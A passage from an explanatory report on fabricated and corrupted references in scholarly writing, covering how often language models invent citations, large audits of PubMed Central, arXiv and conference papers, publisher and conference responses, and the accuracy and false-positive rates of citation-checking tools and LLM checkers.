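| Venue (invented, wrong, or added to a preprint) | 3 | A paper from the NeurIPS conference listed under ICML | 4 |
| Date or version | 2 | A publication year of 2030 | 0 |
| DOI that leads nowhere | 1 | A real paper with an invented DOI | 10 |
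| Details mixed from several papers | 1 | One paper's authors with another's title | 0 |

Fabricated references make up 50 of the 72 real cases, but those cases come from investigations meant to find fabrications. Corrupted references are probably much more common in everyday work. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, nearly half the entries had an error, but only 14 of 2,793 had three or more details from a different paper.

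People also misspell names and cite the wrong year, so a corrupted reference is weak evidence that an author used AI. Kim and colleagues note that conferences have not agreed on whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue counts as a "hallucinated" citation. An editor who uses that word for both invented sources and real papers cited with errors could accuse an author of inventing a source over a typing error.

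A valid identifier that leads to an unrelated paper is easy to overlook, because the link works. In the *DARU* article, the DOI of a supposed paper by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis opens a study of bone death in rabbits' hips. A checker that tests only whether a DOI works would pass this reference. To catch the error, the checker has to compare the linked paper's title with the title in the manuscript.

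Wikipedia has many such references. In *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, Polygnotus collected the titles of the papers with PubMed IDs from 1 to 1000 and searched Wikipedia for them. Polygnotus counted hundreds of articles that remained after Claude had removed the plausible matches. Wikipedia's list of the tallest buildings in Chicago cites a paper on photosynthesis (PubMed ID 400), and its article on the Arctic char, a fish, cites "Lorazepam in sexual disorders" (PubMed ID 29).

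These cases show that a reference can be complete and accurate but describe the wrong paper. Polygnotus blames ChatGPT, but other editors traced two of the citations to 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so the cases don't show how often language models make this mistake.

### How often models invent a reference

In 2023, William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked for all 636 works the models cited. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. People still quote these figures, but both models are long out of date.

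Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ran a larger test on ten later models without web search and looked for their references in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The share of references without a confident match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model with web search rechecked 75 of the unmatched references and found that eight were real. If that proportion holds for every model, the true range is roughly 10% to 51%.

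Six of the ten were the small, cheap versions that companies often use for routine work. Newer versions were not always better. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude Haiku 3.5, at 48.8%, while GPT-5 mini did far better than GPT-4o mini, at 45.3%. All ten models had more unmatched references when Naser asked for recent work rather than classic papers, and the overall gap was 19 percentage points.

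In Naser's tests, no model produced a formal citation when the prompt asked a question without requesting references. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication. He did not test editing, so his finding is compatible with Topaz's account. Topaz's tool was editing a text that already contained citations, and a model might continue that pattern by adding another.

Strict citation requirements may also increase the risk of faulty references. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, checked 36 documents written by Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. They found more invalid or inconsistent references in documents with stricter citation requirements. The sample is small, but a journal style that requires a DOI for every entry could have the same effect on a model that cannot look DOIs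 up.

There is less evidence on models with search. Rao and Callison-Burch named a real paper in every prompt, so their figure of 1.8% is the share of details that were invented, and we can infer little from it about how often models invent whole works. A model has more opportunity to invent sources in a literature review, where it chooses them itself.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely fabricated references, although some still do. They class the 2023 finding as "expired", which means that the trend across newer models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. For the original 55%, that threshold is 11%. Even a 1% rate would put at least one false reference into about four in ten lists of 50, if the errors were independent. Models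 that no longer invent papers can still get their page numbers wrong.

### Formatting from a database record

A safer method is to take the reference's details from a database and let ordinary software write them out. Suppose an author wants to repair the Harwood entry from the sample passage, which gives the year as 2016 and has no volume or page numbers:

1. The tool resolves the identifier, which means finding the record that belongs to it. If the entry has no DOI or PubMed ID, the tool searches for the title, and the author confirms the match.
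2. It fetches the publisher's record, which has the authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages in separate fields.
3. A citation-style program, such as BibTeX or the reference manager Zotero, prints those fields in the journal's style. If the record has no issue number, the program leaves it out.
4. The tool compares the result with the author's entry. The title and author match, so this is probably the right paper. The tool reports that the year differs and that it has added the volume and pages. The author then accepts or rejects each change.

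If the entries in a BibTeX file are already complete and correct, the author needs only the third step. A language model can help with the first step by picking out the title and authors from an untidy reference, but it doesn't need to write the final entry.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a partial version of this method with clibib, a program that fetches records through Zotero's servers. Their models still wrote the final entries. In one set-up, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web and called clibib themselves. The share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but the models also introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct.

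In the other set-up, software fetched the record, and all three models then revised their earlier entries against it. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the correct fields. Rao and Callison-Burch credit separating the search from the revision. But some of the advantage must come from the software starting with the paper's known web address or DOI, which the models in the previous set-up had to find.

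The size of the gain is also uncertain because the researchers used clibib to build much of their answer key. If a record contained an error that the other databases didn't reveal, a model that copied the error would have scored a point.

### What a database record cannot fix

In the set-up where the models called clibib themselves, 11% of lookups found no record. The share was 15% for recent papers and 18% for papers on AI, many of which are workshop papers or preprints. When a lookup finds no record, the tool should leave the author's entry unchanged and report this. If a model fills in the entry instead, it may introduce errors.

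A title search can also return the wrong paper. Rao and Callison-Burch's software compared titles by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined, ignoring very common words. It treated a score of 0.3 or more as a possible match. For example, the invented titles "Sleep and memory in older adults" and "Sleep and memory in children" share two of five distinct words, so they score 0.4 and would pass. The model then compared the titles again before using the record. A tool without that second check would replace a correct reference with a real but irrelevant one.

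Even when a tool finds the right paper, that paper may have several correct records. Of the 997 papers that Rao and Callison-Burch first collected, 134 had both a preprint and a published version, and in quantum computing the share was 45%. The versions can differ in title, authors, year and results. Databases don't record which version the author read, so a tool that automatically replaces preprints with journal articles may send readers to a version that no longer contains the cited result.

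The record itself may be wrong, as on the repository page that gives Harwood's first page as 1474. Databases also disagree with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch settled conflicting years by majority vote, and removed 20 papers because the databases disagreed on the year or listed items such as editorials as research articles. The majority can still be wrong, because several databases may have copied the same mistake from one source. When a record and the author's entry conflict, the author should check the published paper.

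## How many fabricated references reach print, and how publishers respond

Fabricated references are rare in any one journal, but even a tiny rate produces many of them across millions of papers. In May 2026, two teams each published an audit of about 2.5 million papers. Both found a steep rise in fabricated references since language models came into use, but their rates for PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of full papers, differ by a factor of about 20.

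### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz, whose own commentary had picked up a false reference from a chatbot, led the audit that appeared in *The Lancet*. His team scanned PubMed Central's open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces much of their letter, which describes these steps:

1. The software collected 125.6 million references and kept the 97.1 million (77%) that carried a PubMed ID.
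2. It fetched the record for each ID from PubMed and Crossref and compared it with the reference.
3. Where the two disagreed, pattern matching removed references that the software had misread. Claude 3.5 Haiku then removed those that looked like loose versions of a real title.
4. The software searched for the rest in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
5. It classed a reference as fabricated if no database had it. If a database did have it, the reference was a real work with the wrong identifier, which the team counted as an error.

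The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026 (up to 18 February). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, and that the rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers.

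Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the software's classifications and estimated its precision at 91%. The team did not measure the detection rate, so the number of fabricated references the software missed is unknown.

Accounts of the audit disagree about which references it covered. Badalova and Mayr say it verified references with "a DOI or PubMed ID", but according to the letter, it kept only those with a PubMed ID. The difference matters because authors seldom type PubMed IDs into their reference lists. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers or PubMed Central add most of them later, with matching software. A work that doesn't exist should then get no ID, unless the software mistakes it for a similar real paper. If the reader is right, requiring a PubMed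 ID excluded most of the fabricated references before the checking began.

### Counting the excess over the old error rate

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched by title, without needing identifiers, for 111 million references from PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. Initially, 4.9% of the references had no match in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Using GPT-4o mini to filter out references to websites and other non-academic sources cut the share to 2.33%. Cleaning up badly extracted titles cut it to 1.54%, and a Google Scholar search lowered it further.

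Many of the titles still unmatched belonged to real works and had failed to match because of garbled text or gaps in the databases. Such failures also happened before language models, so Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier share of unmatched titles as the normal error rate and counted only the excess. In a hypothetical example, if 1% of titles had no match in 2022 and 1.27% had none in August 2025, the excess would be 0.27 percentage points. This method gives an estimate for a whole archive but can't show whether a particular reference is fabricated.

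In August 2025, the excess was 0.27% for PubMed Central, 0.21% for bioRxiv, 0.39% for arXiv and 1.91% for SSRN. The team used these rates to estimate that there were 146,932 fabricated references in the four archives for 2025. The figure is partly a projection, because the data stop in August. Almost two thirds of the August count comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined a random 10% of papers.

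The estimate depends on the normal error rate staying constant. If authors had started citing more preprints too new to be in the databases, for instance, those references would look like fabrications. The team's sensitivity tests gave similar results, and the excess was larger in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). Some of the rise could still have other causes, but language models are the most likely explanation for most of it.

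### Why the two rates differ

The Lancet audit checked about 39 references per paper. In the last quarter of 2025, it found 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or one in 7,700 of the references checked (0.013%). Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is one in 370.

The PubMed ID filter could account for most of this gap. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, 10,000 references from PubMed Central would include 27 fabricated ones. At the Lancet rate, the 7,700 of them with a PubMed ID would include one. If both rates are right, the other 26 are among the 2,300 references without an ID, or about one in 90 of those. That is plausible if matching software supplies the IDs, because references it can't match are left without one.

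The two teams also removed false matches differently. Topaz's team filtered references one at a time, and each filter could discard a fabricated reference along with the false alarms. For example, the letter treats a reference titled "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" as a careless version of a much longer real title. In Zhao and colleagues' method, a title that far from the original might count as unmatched. If models reword titles more often than people used to, the excess includes some corrupted references.

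A smaller study suggests that the Lancet figure is much too low. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference screening, examined about 4,000 publications from 2025. The company's software ranked them by how suspicious they looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Of those, 65 had at least one reference that seemed not to exist. That is 1.6% of the sample, about seven times the Lancet audit's share for 2025, even though nobody hand-checked the other 3,900. The sample covered all subjects at five large publishers, so it is only roughly comparable with the Lancet audit of biomedical papers.

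### Counts from conferences

Computer science conferences publish their papers openly, and several groups have searched them for fabricated references. The best-known count is *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, in which Shmatko, Adam and colleagues used a product their company sells to check 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They say they found hundreds of false references, and list 100 that they confirmed. The list includes real papers credited to invented authors, and one real paper with only some of its authors wrong.

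*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counted references to works that don't exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, but ignored wrong years and venues. It found far more affected papers at NeurIPS than GPTZero had listed. The paper calls these references "likely" hallucinated. RefChecker, the tool used for the count, also flagged many correct references when Badalova and Mayr tested it.

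Two academic teams confirmed fabricated references by hand. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covered eight conferences on AI and computer security. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language technology. It mainly checked references that mentioned those conferences or arXiv, and stopped after the first fabricated one in each paper. The organisers of ACL 2026 made their own count, which ACL published in a statement.

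| Count | Papers searched | Papers affected | Who or what confirmed the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | 51 or 53 (about 1.1%) | The vendor |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | About 5%, with two or more each | Software with web search |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight conferences, 2020–2025 | 604 (1.07%) | 16 people, over about a month |
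| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2024 | 20 (0.28%) | The researchers |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | 275 (2.59%) | The researchers |
| ACL | Accepted papers, ACL 2026 | More than 100 | Senior organisers |

GPTZero's page gives both 51 and 53 as the number of papers.

People who check by hand reject most of what the software flags, as expected when fabricated references are so rare. Sakai and colleagues confirmed 295 of 2,950 flagged papers, and Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 of 2,530 flagged references. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references.

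Extraction errors can inflate an audit's count of fabricated references. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, withdrew his earlier finding that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. His software had read the references from PDFs and often captured extra text after a DOI, which made valid DOIs look invented. It had also extracted no references from 16 of the papers. When he used the authors' source files instead, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), 11 of them in two papers.

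### What a count says about the cause

These counts cannot show that a language model produced a particular reference. In Xu and colleagues' data, the rate of invalid references in 2025 was 81% above the average for 2020 to 2024, so invalid references were already appearing in earlier years. One invalid reference appeared in as many as 16 unrelated papers, which suggests that authors copied it from each other. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent ACL paper listed in Google Scholar. An author could import that entry into a reference manager without using AI.

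Copying also hides fabrications from the auditors. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it consistently, so a fabricated reference that several papers had already copied would pass.

The Lancet letter names paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. According to CIDRAP, two authors published 11 papers in one surgical journal that together contained 15 fabricated references.

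The counts are even less useful for determining when a reference entered the manuscript, because a finished reference list looks the same whether a model added the entry while drafting, polishing or formatting. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors have traced faulty references to, for example, a translation tool, and shown that the rest of the paper was sound.

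Timing doesn't settle the matter either. Both audits date the sharp rise to mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's team points to the time journals take to publish, but Zhao and colleagues found the same delay on preprint servers, where papers appear quickly. They suggest the rise came with AI search and research assistants, which add citations automatically. That would make literature searching a bigger source of fabricated references than editing, but they did not test the idea.

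### Screening by conferences and arXiv

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) checked submissions for fabricated references before it accepted papers. ICLR (2026) describes a system that extracted the references from each submission and checked them against databases and the web. The organisers report "a significant false positive rate". For example, the system flagged references to real papers with foreign-language titles because authors had translated the titles into English. At least three people therefore reviewed each flagged submission. The organisers rejected every submission with a confirmed fabricated reference, without further review, and let authors appeal.

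GPTZero, which worked with ICLR, told Naddaf and Quill that it had screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000. About 1,000 manuscripts had flagged citations. The organisers would not say how many they rejected for this reason, but they rejected only 779 of the 19,525 submissions for violations of any kind.

ACL 2026 ran its check much later, on the final versions of papers it had already accepted. It rejected more than 100 of them and stated that it makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote the false reference. Their authors must resubmit through the normal process. Sakai and colleagues, whose study appeared in the same conference's proceedings, argue against this kind of penalty because reviewers accepted such papers for their substance and false references can come from databases. They would rather give authors a checking tool before submission.

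EMNLP 2026 went further. According to GPTZero, its screening partner, a single unverifiable reference can get a paper rejected and bar all its authors from submitting to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. NeurIPS has been less definite. According to the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2026), its board's statement suggests that the leadership doesn't know what to do about the affected papers.

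arXiv announced a one-year ban in May 2026. FlowingData (2026) quotes the post by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section. The ban applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output. After it ends, they can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted, as 404 Media reports. Moderators flag the papers and section chairs confirm the evidence, according to daily.dev, and authors can appeal.

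Dietterich's examples of such evidence include hallucinated references and a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. A hallucinated reference is good evidence that nobody looked up the cited work, but weaker evidence that a model was involved, since the author may have copied the entry from a database. The leftover offer is much harder to explain without a model.

arXiv had a lot to catch. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the non-existent references in submissions got past its moderators before the ban existed. The moderators were not checking reference lists systematically, though the papers they rejected had 4.5 times the rate of those they accepted.

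### What journals do

Journals have corrected or retracted very few of the affected papers. When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers with fabricated references. Many of these papers were only months old, and some publishers may not have known about the problem.

Journals can act quickly once somebody complains. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, got an alert that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The cited title resembled one of his preprints, but the reference listed the journal as *Nature* and gave a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint. He reported it in January 2026, and the *International Dental Journal* corrected it in March. A co-author of the dental paper said that a language model had suggested the reference and that it did not affect the conclusions.

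Publishers are stricter with submissions. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws manuscripts with hallucinated references. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns them to the authors and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of bad citations. Alison Johnston, co-editor of the Taylor & Francis journal *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references, and she does not let the authors resubmit.

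It is hard to say how well this screening works. Grounded AI's chief executive says its tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers, which would mean journals stop most of them. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85% of the fabricated references remained. Both can be true, because the second figure excludes manuscripts that journals rejected. Journals may reject many papers with fabricated references but rarely correct the references in those they accept.

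### Whether to retract

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue in a commentary accompanying the Lancet audit that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference. Authors take responsibility for the whole paper when they sign it, and retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully.

Topaz disagrees. He told Retraction Watch that he would retract a paper whose conclusions depend on the false references, such as one in the audit where 18 of 30 appeared to be fabricated. He thinks a correction is more proportionate for one or two incidental references. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, also wants the decision to depend on how the paper uses the citation. He and Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University argue that a fabricated reference can amount to fabricated data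 in a literature review or a bibliometric study, where the references are the evidence. PLOS, an open-access publisher, says misconduct requires intent, and it leaves the author's institution to judge that.

Much of the dispute is about whether one false reference is a sign of other problems in a paper. Cabanac compares such a paper to a plane with missing bolts, but Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, quotes a colleague who considers hallucinated references "very much typos". In İlter's sample, the two papers with the most fabricated references also had many other citation problems, so several false references are a good reason to examine the whole paper. A single one is much weaker evidence, since a chatbot can insert it while polishing sound work, as happened to Topaz. Under Bauchner and Rivara's rule, his commentary would have faced retraction if the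 journal had noticed the reference only after publication.

Their point about deterrence is also weak for now, because authors have little reason to fear a penalty that journals almost never apply. Checking every submission would make detection far more likely. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of their scan at about four cents per paper, but the larger burden is the time people spend confirming what the software flags.

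## How citation checkers decide, and where they go wrong

The work a citation checker leaves for people depends mainly on the share of correct references it wrongly flags. In published tests, that share ranges from zero to 98%.

### From a PDF to a verdict

Most checkers follow the same steps, and a correct reference can fail at any of them. They first convert the PDF to text and split the reference list into entries. If a page number or part of the next entry ends up in the entry for Harwood's paper in the sample passage, the checker will search for a title that doesn't exist. Badalova and Mayr name faulty extraction as a common problem in the tools they tested.

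Next, the checker splits the entry into authors, title, journal and year. Harwood's title ends in a question mark, so a program that expects a full stop there might treat the journal's name as part of the title. Kim and colleagues found a bug of this kind in their own software for converting references from APA style. The software dropped the last author from lists such as "A, B, & C", so their checker flagged correct references for missing an author. It also flagged some faulty references for the wrong reason, and these counted as detections, so its detection rate and false positive rate were both too high.

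The checker then searches one or more databases. HalluCiteChecker, a tool by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, searches local copies of the ACL Anthology (papers on language technology), arXiv and DBLP (a computer science bibliography). Harwood's paper is probably in none of them, because it appeared in a journal about writing. Larger databases, such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, also have gaps. New preprints can take weeks or months to appear in them, and many books, chapters and websites never do. When Kim and colleagues turned Walters and Wilder's ChatGPT references into a test set, they left out books, chapters and websites, about 32% of the total, because the checkers had no way to find them.

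A search can also fail because the database doesn't answer. In one of Kim and colleagues' runs, 54% of the references had at least one search that never finished. With proper access keys and a steadier pace of requests, the share fell to 10%, and the run took less than half as long because the tool spent less time on retries. If a checker treats an unanswered request as "no record found", a real paper can look fabricated just because a server was busy.

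When the search returns candidates, the checker has to decide whether any of them is the cited work. Kim and colleagues' own checker, bibtex-updater, gives each candidate a score:

> score = 0.7 × title similarity + 0.3 × author overlap

To measure title similarity, the checker sorts the words of each title alphabetically and compares the letters. Author overlap is the number of names the two lists share, divided by the number of distinct names across both. A reference to "Attention Is All You Want" that lists the right authors scores about 0.88 for its title and 1 for its authors, or 0.92 overall, against the real "Attention Is All You Need". The score is enough to identify the right paper, but the checker still has to compare the titles again to find the wrong word.

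A strict comparison catches that error but also rejects harmless variations. The tested version of bibtex-updater listed alternative names for only 17 machine-learning venues, so it flagged many references with ordinary journal abbreviations such as "Proc. Natl. Acad. Sci. U.S.A."

Finally, the checker turns what it found into a verdict, but some references will still be unclear. In one test, bibtex-updater could not settle 154 of 1,119 references. When Kim and colleagues counted these as correct, the tool had a detection rate of 82.0% and a false positive rate of 5.1%. Counting them as faulty raised the rates to 98.7% and 14.0%, although the searches were the same.

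### Five tools on the same references

Badalova and Mayr tested five research tools on three papers with 104 references. They had checked the references by hand and found faults in 33, including wrong titles, mismatched authors and dead DOIs. The rates in this table are calculated from their published counts.

| Tool | Faulty references found | Detection rate | Correct references flagged | False positive rate |
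|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 97% | 36 of 71 | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 94% | 34 of 71 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 88% | 28 of 71 | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 73% | 53 of 71 | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 55% | 20 of 71 | 28% |

CheckIfExist found nearly all the faulty references but also flagged almost half of the correct ones. HalRef flagged correct references slightly more often than faulty ones, so its flags were no more useful than random ones. It is designed for PDFs in the ACL conference layout, which may explain some of its errors.

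The test is small. One paper supplied 26 of the 33 faulty references, so the detection rates mostly reflect how the tools handled that paper's references. With only 71 correct references, CheckIfExist's actual false positive rate could be from about 36% to 60%. But even HalluCiteChecker's false positive rate of 28%, the lowest in the test, would mean 14 false flags in a list of 50 correct references.

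### Language models as checkers

HALLMARK, Kim and colleagues' benchmark, is much larger, with 1,036 correct references and 1,490 faulty ones, 2,526 in all. Nearly all the correct ones are for papers from five machine-learning and AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the faulty ones by altering real references or having a model invent new ones, and took 108 from published papers.

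The tests covered 12 language models judging each reference from memory, a program that only checks whether the DOI works, several agents with search tools, and bibtex-updater. The table shows some of the results on the 1,119 references in the development set. The last two columns give the precision that follows from each pair of rates if 2% or 0.27% of references are faulty.

| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.27% |
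|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI check only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 6% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% | 0.5% |
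| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% | 4.2% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% | 6.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 found almost the same share of the faulty references, but DeepSeek wrongly flagged more than four times as many correct ones.

Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 100 references. When allowed enough output to finish their answers, these models found 63% to 70% of the faulty references, and each flagged at most one of the 30 correct ones. These results are encouraging, but even a model that flagged none of the 30 correct references could still have a false positive rate of around 10%.

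### What a flag is worth

Precision depends on the base rate, and Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship:

> precision = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The first product is the share of all references that the checker rightly flags. The second is the share that it wrongly flags. For Claude Opus 4.7, with a base rate of 2%:

> (0.906 × 0.02) / (0.906 × 0.02 + 0.154 × 0.98) = 0.0181 / 0.1690 = 10.7%

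Kim and colleagues consider 2% realistic for a conference but admit that the evidence for it is loose. With Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central, 0.27%, the calculation becomes:

> (0.906 × 0.0027) / (0.906 × 0.0027 + 0.154 × 0.9973) = 0.0024 / 0.1560 = 1.6%

About one flag in nine is right at the higher base rate, and about one in 64 at the lower. The 0.27% figure excludes corrupted references, so more of the flags would mark some kind of mistake, but few would mark an invented source.

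The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that any given reference is faulty, multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate. That ratio is 5.9 for Opus 4.7 and 9.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini's flags are more often right whatever the share of faulty references, even though it misses more than half of them.

If 2% of references are faulty, the odds are 1 to 49, so the ratio must reach 49 before half the flags are right. To reach that, even a checker that found every faulty reference could wrongly flag only about 2% of the correct ones. At a base rate of 0.27%, the limit is about 0.27%, and no checker in the table comes close to that.

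An author can tolerate a higher proportion of false alarms than a conference can. On a correct list of 50 references, Opus 4.7 would raise about eight false alarms, which an author who has the papers at hand can dismiss quickly. Kim and colleagues give the example of a conference with 10,000 submissions of 50 references each. If 2% of those references were faulty, Opus would flag about 75,000 correct ones and bibtex-updater about 25,000. At five minutes per flag, checking even the 25,000 would take more than 2,000 hours. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against rejecting papers automatically. They want each flag to list the databases searched and what each returned, so that the author can respond.

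### Which errors get through

Models working from memory had the most trouble with references that listed another paper's authors or had one or two wrong words in the title. The median model caught 52% of the first kind and 67% of the second, but at least 81% of every other main type. GPT-5.1 flagged every invented venue and every placeholder name, such as "John Doe", but only 45% of the swapped author lists. A model can recognize a placeholder without knowing the paper, but it has to remember who wrote the paper to notice that real researchers are wrongly credited with it.

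Citation errors made by language models can be harder to catch than those in the HALLMARK benchmark. The checker bibtex-updater found 98.5% of HALLMARK's swapped author lists. Among 341 references that ChatGPT wrote for Walters and Wilder's study, it found all 139 that were fabricated but only 3 of the 12 with wrong authors. For the ones it missed, it located the real paper by title but returned no verdict.

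GPT-4, the better of the two ChatGPT versions, made errors that were harder to detect. It invented fewer works than GPT-3.5 and made subtler mistakes when citing real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the faulty references from GPT-3.5 and 58% of those from GPT-4. If newer models have continued this trend, a checker that is good at finding invented papers will miss a growing share of the errors they make.

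### Papers newer than the model

A model that works from memory has never seen papers published after its training data ends, and many models flag unfamiliar papers as fabricated. Kim and colleagues tested this with 300 correct references to papers from 2024 and 2025. False positive rates rose from 41% on older papers to 76% on these for GPT-5.1, and from 15% to 76% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, flagged 99% of the papers from 2025.

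Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 12%. Their training data is more recent, so they may have seen some of the papers. To test this, the researchers gave Opus 150 of the titles and asked who wrote each paper. It answered correctly for only 29% but accepted 84% of the rest, so memory doesn't fully explain its low rate.

Even these models failed on the newest papers. The benchmark includes 35 real preprints from February 2026, and 15 of the 18 checkers with stored results flagged all of them. In a separate test on biomedical papers from 2026, the date was the stated reason for 89% of the models' false flags, with explanations such as "2026 is in the future".

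Reminding models that their knowledge has an end date helps only some of them. With the reminder, GPT-5.1 no longer wrongly flagged any recent papers, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the recent references and 53% of the old ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" more selectively, for 49% of recent references and 9% of old ones, and its false positive rate on the rest fell from 19% to 10%.

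False flags also affect some authors more than others. Averaged over the 18 checkers, the false positive rate was 44% for papers from ICML, a machine-learning conference, and 9% for papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference. In the public data, none of the ICML references had a DOI and all of the CVPR references did.

### When one failed search counts as proof

The agents in HALLMARK made poor use of database access, which should have solved the problem of unfamiliar papers. When GPT-5.1 could make up to five searches per reference, its detection rate rose from 84% to 97%, but its false positive rate rose from 41% to 48%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call bibtex-updater as a tool, its false positive rate rose from 13% to 43%.

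Kim and colleagues blame how the agents read the search results. The agents tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although real papers are often missing from individual databases. To isolate this effect, the researchers searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for each title without a language model, then applied three rules to the same results.

| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
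|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if none has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The last rule cuts false flags to a fifteenth but misses three quarters of the faulty references. Most of the missed references have a real title but some other detail wrong, so a title search finds a match. A checker also needs to compare the other details, and to look further when a single search fails.

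The false positive rate depends on how well the databases cover the field. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater as a tool had a rate of 47% on the machine-learning papers and 4.5% on Walters and Wilder's references, which are all to journal articles.

### The same model with a different prompt or date

A checker's published rates may not hold with a different prompt. Kim and colleagues tried four prompts on 150 references. Switching from the standard prompt to a shorter one lowered GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 58% to 21%, but also lowered its detection rate from 91% to 72%. The models ranked in almost the same order with every prompt, so such a test is better for choosing between models than for predicting how many false flags a journal will get.

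The rates can also change when the user changes nothing. On May 5, 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the correct references. On September 2, with the same prompt, references and settings, it wrongly flagged 15.4%. It also detected more of the incorrect references, 91% compared with 75% in May. If 2% of references were incorrect, the share of its flags that were right would have fallen from 17.6% to 10.7%, by Bayes' rule.

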